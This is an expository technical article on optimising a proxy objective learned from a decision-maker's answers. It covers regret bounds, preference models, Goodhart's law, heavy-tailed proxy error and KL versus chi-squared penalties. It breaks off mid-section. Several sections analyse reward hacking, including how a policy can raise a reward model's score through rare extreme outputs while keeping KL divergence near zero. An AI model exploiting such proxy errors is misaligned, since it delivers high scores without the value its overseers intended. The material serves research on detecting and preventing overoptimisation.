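# Optimising a proxy when the true objective is unknown and is learned from a decision-maker's answers

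## The true objective, the proxy and the decision-maker's answers

Optimisation under an unknown objective is the problem of finding the option a person values most when nobody has written down what makes one option better than another. An optimiser, a program that searches for the highest-scoring option, needs a formula for the score, but the person has only preferences. The optimiser therefore maximises a proxy, which is a stand-in formula, shows the person what it found, and uses their reaction to correct the proxy. Some search engines and recommendation services work this way, and so does the training of language models on human preferences.

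The *true objective* is the function the person wants maximised, which the optimiser never observes directly. The *proxy* is the function the optimiser maximises instead. A programmer may write it by hand or fit it to data. The *decision-maker* is the person, panel or simulated stand-in whose reactions carry information about the true objective. An *answer* is one of these reactions, such as a choice between two options, a corrected option or a rating.

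Different fields use different names for the true objective, the proxy, the decision-maker and the answers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a designer with a true reward function and an agent that optimises a proxy reward, because the designer's preferences are too complex to specify exactly. In *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization* (2018), the decision-maker is an expert, the proxies are "surrogate" objectives, and the answers are decisions the expert has already taken, so nobody needs to ask the expert any questions.

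### The loop, on a small example

The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Maximise the current proxy over the available options.
2. Show the decision-maker the result.
3. Receive an answer.
4. Revise the proxy to agree better with that answer.

In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) studied a version in which the user answers by correcting the option offered. The corrected option is better than the original, but usually not the best available. In *Coactive Critiquing*, Teso, Dragone and Passerini (2016) extended this to users who care about something the program has no variable for, with trip planning as one example.

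Suppose a planner has three trips to choose from. The traveller's true value for a trip is the sum of its cheapness, speed and comfort, but the planner has data only on cheapness and speed.

| Trip | Cheapness | Speed | Comfort | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coach | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Crowded train | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Quiet train | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |

The planner starts with a hand-written proxy, three times cheapness plus speed. The coach scores 16 and each train 13, so it offers the coach. The traveller finds the crowded train and sends it back as an improvement. The planner then revises its weights with the rule Shivaswamy and Joachims used, which adds the features of the returned option and subtracts those of the offered one. The weight on cheapness goes from 3 to 1 and the weight on speed from 1 to 4. Each train now scores 19 and the coach 9.

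In the second round the two trains tie, and the planner happens to offer the crowded one. The traveller says the quiet one is better. This time the subtraction gives zero, because the trains are equally cheap and equally fast, so the weights don't change. No weights on cheapness and speed could put one train above the other. The planner of Teso and colleagues then asks the traveller why the quiet train is better. The traveller mentions comfort, the planner adds comfort as a new feature with weight zero, and the same update rule raises that weight to 1. The quiet train now scores 22, the crowded train 21 and the coach 10, so the planner offers the quiet train in the third round.

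The planner's final weights are 1, 4 and 1, while the traveller's are 1, 1 and 1. The planner has found the best trip without finding the true objective. With the same weights, it might well choose the wrong trip from a different list, such as one that includes a very fast and very expensive flight.

### Regret, and what a convergence guarantee promises

*Regret* is the true value of the best available option minus that of the option offered. The best trip is worth 10 and the offers were worth 7, 9 and 10, so the regrets are 3, 1 and 0. Total regret is 4 and average regret over the three rounds is 4/3. A person analysing the method can use regret to judge it, but the planner cannot compute it because it never observes a true value.

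A *convergence guarantee* is a theorem that puts a ceiling on regret, or on the number of questions needed to come within some margin ε of the best value. For the update rule above, Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that after T rounds with error-free answers

average regret ≤ 2R‖w‖ / (α√T).

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the decision-maker's true weight vector and R is an upper bound on the length of any option's feature vector. The helpfulness of the answers is measured by α, a number between 0 and 1. Each answer must close at least a fraction α of the gap between the offer and the best option. The traveller's first answer gained 2 points out of a possible 3 and the second gained 1 out of 1, so α is 2/3.

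Setting the right-hand side equal to ε and solving for T gives the number of questions, T = (2R‖w‖/αε)², so halving ε quadruples T. For a planner that has all three features from the start and begins with zero weights, the trip figures (R² = 34, ‖w‖² = 3) give 918 rounds for an average regret of 1. The worked example needed only three rounds to find the best trip, which shows how pessimistic a worst-case bound can be on an easy problem. A search engine with millions of queries can easily run 918 rounds, but the guarantee is close to useless for one traveller planning one holiday.

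Shivaswamy and Joachims also constructed a problem on which every learning method has average regret of order 1/√T. Each round depends on a feature that no earlier round involved, so past answers don't help. A faster general guarantee therefore requires further assumptions about the problem or the answers.

A bound on average regret is also a weaker guarantee than it may sound. If average regret is at most ε, at least one offer came within ε of the best, but the bound doesn't identify which one.

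### Three sources of error

The proxy can go wrong because it leaves something out, because the optimiser has estimated it from too few answers, or because the answers themselves are wrong. All three happen to trip planners, and the regret bound of Teso and colleagues has a separate term for each:

average regret ≤ 2R‖w‖ / (α√T) + (average answer error)/α + (average missing value)/α.

"Missing value" is the part of each improvement that comes from features the planner does not yet have. In the second round, the whole improvement of 1 point was missing value.

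More rounds repair the shortage of answers. That is the term with √T in it, and it shrinks whatever the problem.

Repeating an answer does not add a missing feature to the proxy. However many times the traveller sent back the quiet train, the planner's two weights would not change. The loop can repair this error only if an answer can add a feature, as the answer to "why?" did, and only if the traveller can express the reason in terms the planner can calculate. Giving a reason also takes effort, so Teso and colleagues had their program ask for one only when no set of weights fitted all the answers so far. A careless answer can produce the same contradiction as a missing feature, so with noisy users the program might ask for a reason every round. Teso and colleagues reported that this did not happen in their experiments with simulated users, and that a more elaborate test, meant to tell noise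 from missing features, brought no improvement.

Shivaswamy and Joachims showed that a bound on *expected* regret needs the answers to be helpful only on average, so occasional errors in both directions do little lasting harm. Answers that consistently err in one direction need different methods, because if the errors average half a point and α is 2/3, the upper bound on average regret never drops below 0.75, however long the loop runs.

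Shivaswamy and Joachims had some evidence on how often real answers are wrong, from 16 students who each used Google to answer ten questions. They moved the results a student clicked to the top of the ranking, then compared the new ranking with the original using relevance judgments by five assessors. The new ranking was better on about 60% of queries and worse on about 10%. In most of the remaining cases, the clicks didn't change the ranking. The study is small and covers one kind of answer, but it suggests that even indirect feedback is right far more often than it is wrong.

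### Goodhart's law and KL divergence

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens to a learned proxy: a high score goes with real quality at first, but strong optimisation pushes towards unusual outputs that the proxy's training data barely covered, where the score no longer matches quality. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which raising the proxy further lowers the true objective.

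*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) proves an upper bound on the regret from maximising a proxy. The bound has two parts. The first is small as long as the proxy does not badly underrate every good option, and the second is the largest overestimate of any option in the set. If the proxy values both trains correctly but the coach at 2 instead of 7, the planner still offers the quiet train and has no regret. If it values the coach at 11, the planner offers the coach, with a regret of 3. A single overestimate can therefore cause regret, and a search over more options has more chances to find one.

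It helps, then, to have a measure of how hard an optimiser has pushed. A *policy* is a rule or distribution for choosing outputs, and the *reference policy* is the one from which optimisation starts. *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the new distribution p has moved from the reference q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q), summed over the possible outputs.

A planner serving many travellers starts with a reference policy of offering the coach to half of them and the train to the other half. After some optimisation, it offers the train 90% of the time. The divergence of the new policy from the reference is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37. If the planner offered only the train, the divergence would be ln 2, about 0.69. It is zero if the two policies are identical and infinite if the new policy offers something the reference never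 would. Swapping the two policies in the formula changes the result from 0.37 to 0.51. In language-model training, developers commonly subtract a multiple of the divergence from the proxy to penalise the model for moving away from its starting policy.

KL divergence measures only movement. A planner can move a long way towards the quiet train and do nothing but good.

### What comparisons can reveal

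A choice between two options is about the easiest answer to give, and turning choices into values takes a model of how people choose. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents as the standard basis for a *reward model*, a proxy fitted to human preferences. The chance that the decision-maker prefers option i, with value vᵢ, to option j, with value vⱼ, is

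P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(vᵢ − vⱼ)).

The quiet train is worth 10 and the crowded train 9, so the traveller picks the quiet train with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.73. The coach is worth 3 points less than the quiet train, so the traveller picks the quiet train over the coach with probability 0.95. If two options are worth the same, the traveller picks each with probability one half.

The formula can also be used to calculate differences in value from choice probabilities. If the traveller picks the quiet train 73% of the time, the difference is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. This gives only differences, since adding 100 to every value leaves every probability unchanged. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical condition for this to work on a fixed set of items: a chain of recorded wins has to lead from every item to every other. If trips to Paris have been compared only with each other,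 and trips to Rome only with each other, the planner can't calculate the difference in value between a Paris trip and a Rome trip.

The recovery depends on the traveller being inconsistent. Someone who always picks the better trip will pick the quiet train every time, whether it is better by 1 point or by 50, so their choices don't show how much better it is. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that noiseless comparisons generally determine only the order of the options, whereas noisy comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model also determine the differences in value.

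Knowing the order of the trips is enough to pick one from a list, but not when an option's outcome depends on chance. Suppose a booking gives even odds of the quiet train or the coach, so it is worth 8.5 on average. The crowded train, worth 9, is the better choice. If the crowded train were worth 7.5, the order of the three trips would be the same, but the booking would be the better choice.

Researchers disagree about how far the recovered differences can be trusted. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result requires unlimited data and exactly this form of noise. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that real datasets usually contain only one comparison per pair, which gives no frequency from which to infer a difference. A proxy built on shared features reduces this problem, because answers about many pairs inform the same few weights, but the result then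 depends entirely on the formula being right. Whitfill and Slocum also point out that people will almost always prefer a text without an obvious spelling error, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the two frequencies are similar even though the medical choice matters far more.

Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for an improvement. They collected over 25,000 such figures from five labellers and found the distribution more peaked than the logistic curve they take Bradley–Terry to imply. This test seems weak, because Bradley–Terry describes how repeated answers about *one* pair vary, while the figures pool thousands of pairs. The point about spelling and medicine does not depend on this test.

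*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people whose choices depend on value, on how much attention they pay, and on a default pull towards one option. Any set of values can reproduce the observed choice frequencies exactly if combined with the right pattern of defaults. So the traveller who picks the quiet train 73% of the time may value it 1 point more, or may have no preference and tend to tap whatever the app lists first. More answers would not tell these apart if the quiet train were always listed first, but changing the order of the list would help.

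## Judging whether a fixed proxy can be maximised safely

Suppose the traveller stops answering, and the planner has only a proxy built from the answers so far. It could maximise that proxy over every trip on the market, use it only to pick from a short list, or ignore it and offer what travellers usually book. The right choice depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed and on how different the offered trips would be from the kinds of trips on which the proxy has been checked.

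### A favourable case

Suppose true value and proxy score follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.7 across a large population of options, and both are measured in standard deviations from their averages. The planner draws 100 options at random and picks the one with the highest proxy score. That option's score averages 2.51, and its true value averages 0.7 × 2.51, or 1.76. The option with the highest true value among the 100 would average 2.51 in true value, so the expected regret is 0.75.

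Increasing the number of options from 10 to 10,000 raises the proxy gain from 1.54 to 3.85 and the true gain from 1.08 to 2.70. Regret also grows, from 0.46 to 1.16, but searching more options always increases the true gain.

If the proxy is the true value plus an independent error, a correlation of 0.7 between the proxy and the true value means that the error varies about as much as the true value does (its standard deviation is 1.02 times as large). Each extra point of proxy score then consists, on average, of 0.49 points of true value and 0.51 points of error. This split is the same at every score, so the true gain never starts to fall.

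### Heavy-tailed error

The constant split is a special property of the normal distribution. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, which makes extreme values less rare than under a normal distribution. Suppose the true value is still normal, but the error comes from a distribution where the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ for x above 1, shifted so that its mean is zero. This proxy has a correlation of 0.76 with the true value, so by this usual measure it is the better of the two.

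| Options kept, by highest score | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 11 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 60 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 1,450 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 1 in a million | 3.5 | 0.0 |

The heavy-tailed proxy is slightly better under light selection but worthless under strong selection. A true value of 10 standard deviations essentially never occurs, whereas an error of that size occurs in about one in 1,500 options, so a huge score is almost certainly due to error.

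Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved the general version for errors that are independent of the true value. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly strengthened sense) and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value of the selected options eventually returns to the population average as the score threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options grows without limit.

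They also showed that a KL penalty does not remove the danger. For any heavy-tailed proxy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero. It does this by very occasionally producing outputs with enormous scores. With the inverse-cube error above, a policy that scores over 1,000 on one output in 100 raises the average score by about 15, at a divergence of about 0.15. A policy that scores over a million on one output in 100,000 raises the average by the same amount, at a divergence of about 0.0003. Neither policy is necessarily better than the reference policy in true value.

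This proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that under an ordinary KL penalty the score and the divergence would grow together. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, because the easiest way to raise the score further may be to make the rare errors bigger.

In 2024 they tested whether the scores from two open reward models had heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts generated by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, apart from one ambiguous case with random tokens. They also searched directly for sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a divergence of 13.35.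 Both models were small even for 2024, so this reassuring result is weak evidence about the reward models of 2026, but the tests take little compute to repeat.

Light-tailed error is not enough to make a proxy safe to maximise if the size of the error depends on the true value. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true value is normally distributed, and the proxy is exactly right except for options within one standard deviation of average, whose scores carry a normal error with variance 4. The error averages zero at every true value. The highest scores still come almost entirely from these middling options, because only their scores can be raised by error, so ever stricter selection leads to options worth no more than 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it works out as 1, because the better middling options need less error to reach a high score. The conclusion still holds.) Kwa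 and colleagues suspect this kind of dependence in language-model training, where other researchers have measured true quality falling under optimisation even though the tails look light.

### Unhackable proxies

All of this requires knowledge of the error's distribution. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for a condition that would make a proxy safe whatever path the optimiser takes. They define a proxy and a true objective as *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

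J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the expected total value of a policy. If no such pair exists, the two are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy can never lower the true value.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot picks a fixed set of rooms, because cleaning more of the counted rooms never means cleaning fewer rooms in total. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

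The safe proxy becomes unsafe once the robot can randomise. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The first policy has a higher proxy value than the second (1 versus 0.9) but a lower true value (1 versus 1.9).

Skalse and colleagues proved that if the policy set contains an open set (roughly, if policies can vary a little in every direction), then two reward functions form an unhackable pair only if they rank all policies the same way or at least one of them gives every policy the same value. The set of all policies meets this condition, as does the set of policies whose value is within some ε of the best, so ruling out bad policies in advance doesn't help. But if a finite set contains two policies that behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true objective and still distinguishes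 some policies.

Under this extremely strict definition, a single misordered pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the two differ negligibly in true value or no optimiser would ever go from one to the other. The authors acknowledge this, noting that a dishwashing robot's failure to discover a policy that solves climate change is no reason to distrust its proxy. The theorem therefore rules out only unconditional guarantees and does not show how often proxies fail.

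### Why the true value turns down, and when to stop

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often the true value rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised more strongly. They used Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects some value at each step. They generated small mazes, trees and random environments, paired true objectives with proxies at varying distances from them, and optimised each proxy more and more strongly. The true value rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

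Their explanation is geometric. A policy's *occupancy measure* is a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, and each objective corresponds to a direction within it. Optimising a proxy moves the occupancy measure in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then along that face.

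The solid can be pictured as a field in which the true value rises towards the east and the proxy rises in the direction 60° north of east. A walker heading in the proxy's direction moves 50 metres east for every 100 metres walked, so both the proxy and the true value rise. The walker then reaches a fence that runs 30° west of north. Every 100 metres along the fence still takes the walker 50 metres in the proxy's direction, but also 50 metres west, so the true value falls even though neither objective has changed.

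Someone who knows only the proxy can't see which way is east, but might know that the true direction lies within some angle θ of the proxy's. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues uses this angle. Let π₁, π₂, … be the successive policies, ηᵢ the occupancy measure of πᵢ, and ‖R‖ the length of the proxy's vector, counting only directions in which occupancy measures can vary. Stop at the first πᵢ for which

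(J_proxy(πᵢ₊₁) − J_proxy(πᵢ)) / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ × ‖R‖.

The left-hand side is the gain in proxy value per unit of distance moved. If it always shrinks as optimisation proceeds, πᵢ has the highest worst-case true value of any policy on the path, across all true objectives of a given size within θ of the proxy. Otherwise, the rule may stop at a poor point, but it still avoids a fall in true value.

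In the field, θ is 60° and the threshold is sin 60°, about 0.87. The walker's proxy gain along the fence is only 0.5 per unit, so under the rule the walker stops. The walker would also stop if the fence ran due east, where the proxy gain would again be 0.5 per unit, even though following that fence would raise the true value as fast as possible. The rule can't distinguish the two fences because either could be the bad one.

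In the experiments, the stopping rule prevented every fall, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the true value, depending on the environment. The rule also needs a reliable value of θ, because if the real angle is larger than the assumed one, the result may be as bad as with no stopping rule. It would be a reasonable choice for a system where any decline is unacceptable, but a poor one for a system that can tolerate some decline, such as a search engine.

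### Correlation and distance

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replaced the angle with a correlation, which is easier to measure. They require the proxy and the true value to have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. They call such a proxy hackable if a policy that maximises it has a lower true value than the reference policy. Being unhackable in this sense is a much weaker requirement than the one from Skalse and colleagues, since misordered pairs don't matter as long as the final policy beats the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition to state a guarantee for its corrected proxy.

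Their theorem bounds the true gain of any policy that does only things the reference policy sometimes does:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Each gain is relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations under that policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² is another measure of distance from the reference. It is the ratio of the new policy's frequency to the reference policy's for each state and action, minus 1, averaged over the states and actions that occur under the new policy, weighted by how often they occur.

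For picking the best-scoring of n random options, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1, whatever the proxy. With r = 0.7 the theorem gives:

| Options drawn | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if everything is normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| 11 | 1.59 | 0.04 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −3.58 | 1.76 |

The guarantee is highest at 4 options and disappears after 11. It is much lower than in the normal case because it must hold for every joint distribution with that correlation, including heavy-tailed ones. A negative guarantee means that correlation alone can no longer rule out a loss, not that a loss is expected.

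The theorem also suggests that χ² would be a better penalty than KL divergence. Of the two policies that exploited the inverse-cube error, the one with rarer and larger errors had the lower KL divergence (0.0003 against 0.15) but the higher χ² (about 100 million against 100,000). χ² grows with how many times more often a policy produces an output than the reference policy did, whereas KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. A χ² penalty therefore penalises rare, extreme outputs more heavily.

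For agents that act over many steps, a penalty that compares only actions can miss large changes in the states reached. In Laidlaw and colleagues' example, an insulin controller's proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The controller can stay close to the reference policy's actions by giving slightly less insulin at each step, while the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. They therefore penalise the difference between occupancy measures, which include the states reached. In their insulin simulation, maximising the proxy with no penalty produced a true score about eight times as bad as the reference policy's. A KL penalty on actions did no better than the reference, while a χ² penalty on occupancy improved on it by about a third.

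With a language model that gives a single response, the two comparisons coincide, and χ² had only a small advantage over KL. A larger reward model served as the true objective, on which the reference policy scored 16.37. Optimising the proxy lowered the average score to 9.16 with no penalty, but raised it to 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty. All these results use the best penalty strength found for each method, which a practitioner can't identify directly without measuring true value.

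### Accurate on average, useless to maximise

A proxy can have a very low average error and still mislead an optimiser badly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with three states: a resting state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1, and a goal worth M. Each attempt to leave the resting state succeeds with probability ε. The agent then passes through the stepping stone to the goal and returns to the resting state. The best policy always tries to move on, and earns an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step.

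With M = 101 and ε = 0.01, the best policy earns 0.98 per step. Suppose the proxy gives the correct rewards for the resting state and the goal, but 1.01 instead of −1 for the stepping stone. The best policy spends under 1% of its time on the stepping stone, so the proxy's average error on data from that policy is about 0.02. But an agent that maximises the proxy stays on the stepping stone forever, because 1.01 per step is slightly more than the proxy gives for the full cycle. Its true reward is −1 per step, so its regret is 1.98 per step, about a hundred times the average error.

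Low average error guarantees low regret if the data cover every option well enough. Regret is at most twice the largest error on any option, and the largest error is at most the average error divided by the probability of the rarest option. With a million equally likely options, however, an average error of 0.01 allows an error of 10,000 on one of them, and a maximiser would find that option. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that even strong guarantees over the entire space of possible states do not rule out catastrophic proxies.

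More data of the same kind may not help. *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (2015) studied *coverage functions*, such as the number of people who see at least one of a chosen set of billboards. From sample sets and their values, a learner can predict the values of most new sets from the same distribution almost exactly. If it can also query the value of any set, it can find one worth at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best. But with samples alone, no algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 2^(−c√(log n)) of the best value, where n is the number of billboards and c is a constant. This fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows. The limit holds for any distribution of samples and any number of samples polynomial in n.

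The proof uses functions whose good and bad parts look the same in the samples. For example, if every sampled set mixes good and bad billboards in similar proportions, all the sets reach a similar number of people. A learner that always predicts the average will then be nearly right about these sets without identifying which billboards are good.

A later paper, *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions* (2020), attributes this impossibility to samples that carry no information about the function's structure, and avoids it by adding that information to each sample. With billboards, each sample might record which people a set reached as well as how many. For a planner with a fixed proxy, good predictions on ordinary trips are therefore weak evidence about the best trip, unless the data also show what makes a trip good.

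### Very large outcome spaces

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a lower bound, in bits, on how much a designer would have to communicate before a powerful optimiser could safely maximise the resulting proxy. In the paper's model, the agent knows its environment perfectly and fully maximises the proxy, which depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

The paper compares two kinds of ignorance. A policy chosen with no information is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. An agent that skilfully maximises an arbitrary objective may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. A catastrophe, by definition, is an average true value below some threshold s between these two levels. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least

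(1/a) × KL(s‖b)

bits of information about the true objective. Here b is the average true value from maximising the best uninformed objective, plus half its standard deviation, and KL(s‖b) is the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities s and b. The number a describes how attainable outcomes are. For any given outcome, take the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face; a is the highest such chance for any outcome.

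For instance, if s is 0.5 and b is 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If no specific outcome is attainable with a chance above one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so learning the proxy takes at least 4 billion comparisons. The factor 1/a arises because the agent may be unable to reach any given safe outcome, so the proxy has to identify enough of them that at least one is likely to be within reach.

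The bound depends mainly on two assumptions. What is attainable must be independent of what people value, and the values of different outcomes must be independent draws from one distribution. Under the second assumption, learning that one blackout is bad gives the agent no information about the value of any other blackout. The paper relaxes this assumption by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. It argues that the bound would stay nearly as large, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments.

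That form of generalisation seems too limited to settle the matter. In the trip example, three weights determine the value of every possible trip, so an answer about one trip gives information about all of them and the theorem doesn't apply. The central question is whether human preferences over the outcomes of a powerful AI system are more like three weights or more like billions of unrelated facts, and the mathematics doesn't establish which.

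The paper also proves that, however few bits the designer can send, optimising some proxy within that budget beats every uninformed policy, as long as a KL penalty keeps the agent close enough to uninformed behaviour. The result requires a finite set of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in true value. It does not establish whether the proxy a designer already has is suitable, or how strong the penalty should be.

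### Checks to run before maximising

The easiest check is to score a large sample of outputs from the reference policy and look at the highest scores, which requires no answers from the decision-maker. In 10,000 draws from a normal distribution, the highest value averages 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, so a top score 15 standard deviations above it suggests heavy tails. If those extreme scores are errors, capping the proxy removes them. But as Kwa and colleagues point out, the true objective can also be heavy-tailed, as with financial returns, and a cap would then train a trading program to ignore its largest gains and losses.

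If the decision-maker rated some options that were not used to fit the proxy, those ratings can be used to estimate r, the correlation in the bound from Laidlaw and colleagues. The estimate will be rough. With 100 rated options and a measured correlation of 0.7, the true correlation could easily be 0.58, and the guarantee would then hold only up to about 7 options instead of 11. The rated options must also be outputs of the reference policy, because the theorem defines correlation over those outputs.

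Ratings of high-scoring options are even more informative. They can be used to compare the average true value of the top 10% by score with that of the top 1%. The top 1% are clearly better in the normal case but worse with the inverse-cube error, even though the overall correlation is higher with that error. A few dozen ratings can be enough to reveal a large drop, and they also reveal errors that depend on true value, which a plot of the scores alone would not show.

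For an agent that acts over many steps, it helps to log the states it visits as well as its actions, along with the proxy gained per unit of movement. When that ratio falls below the threshold for a believable θ, whether further optimisation helps depends on which side of the proxy the true objective lies, which is unknown. If the list of options is short, someone can inspect the winner. If it is too long for that and there are no ratings near the top, the defensible choices are mild selection, such as the best of four, or the reference policy.

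## Correcting the proxy while optimisation is under way

Optimising a proxy that leaves out part of the true objective can raise the true value for quite a while before starting to lower it. A decision-maker who keeps watching can let the optimiser run while it helps and change the proxy before it does harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives conditions under which this succeeds.

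### A proxy with missing attributes

In this model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute the decision-maker cares about. The true objective U(s) rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute i has a floor bᵢ below which it cannot fall. The proxy depends on only J < L of the attributes and rises with each of them. The optimiser can take any route through the feasible states, as long as it eventually raises the proxy as high as it can go.

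Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers, who are the decision-makers here, care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The true value is the sum of all four attributes. The squares of the attributes can sum to at most 100, which represents the limits of users' attention and of screen space.

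Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the platform starts with a plain chronological feed at (2, 2, 6, 6). The squares sum to 80, so the optimiser can at first raise revenue and engagement without cutting anything. After that, it can raise them further only by cutting diversity and well-being. Suppose it cuts these two equally.

| State | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 6, 6) | 4 | 16 |
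| (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The true value peaks at 20, the highest value of any feasible state. It has fallen back to 16 by the time the proxy reaches 14. The optimiser then removes all the remaining diversity and well-being to raise the proxy by a final 0.14 points. In the paper's version of the example, the true value eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy included.

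### How much an uncorrected proxy can cost

By Theorem 1 of the paper, if the state converges under such a proxy, every omitted attribute k ends at its floor, s_k = b_k. If diversity were still above its floor, the optimiser could cut it slightly and use the freed attention to raise revenue. This would increase the proxy, so the state could not yet have converged.

That outcome is not necessarily bad. If diversity and well-being had a floor of 2 instead of 0, the feed would end at (6.78, 6.78, 2, 2), which is worth 17.56, more than at the start.

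Theorem 2 identifies when the loss has no limit. It requires that for every value u, the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is *compact*, which here means closed and bounded. In words, a state that moves far enough in any direction must become either infeasible or worth less than u. (The set ignores the floors.) Under this condition, take any value u, however low, any incomplete proxy, and any attribute the proxy omits. If that attribute's floor is low enough, maximising the proxy eventually brings the true value down to u or below. The converse also holds: without compactness, there is some incomplete proxy for which this guarantee of harm fails.

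The proof of the harmful direction starts from the state with the highest proxy score among the feasible states worth at least u. Such a state exists by compactness. From there, the optimiser can still raise the proxy score by trading a little of an omitted attribute for a little of a named one. Any feasible state with a higher proxy score than the starting state is worth less than u.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives a smaller example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. The true value is x + y, resources limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ to at most 20, and the proxy is happiness alone. If beauty can't fall below 0, the optimiser ends at about (4.25, 0), with a true value of 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, it ends at about (4.32, −10), with a true value of −5.68. Lowering the floor raises the proxy by only 0.07 but reduces the true value by almost 10.

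Neth uses this example to argue that compactness is a poor explanation of why proxies fail. The condition is too weak, because it holds with a floor of 0, yet someone who starts at (2, 2), worth 4, ends up slightly better off. It is also too strong, because it excludes every true objective that has a lower limit. For example, passing x + y through a logistic curve confines values to between 0 and 1 without changing how states are ranked. The optimiser still drives beauty to its floor, but Theorem 2 no longer applies.

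Both objections seem right. Theorem 2 is about worlds in which things can get arbitrarily bad, and it doesn't show when the true value starts to fall, which someone needs to know to correct the proxy in time.

### Sensitivity and the turning point

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of attribute i as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

The numerator is the true value gained per unit of a small rise in the attribute, and the denominator is the resource the rise uses. Sensitivity is therefore the true value gained per unit of resource used on that attribute.

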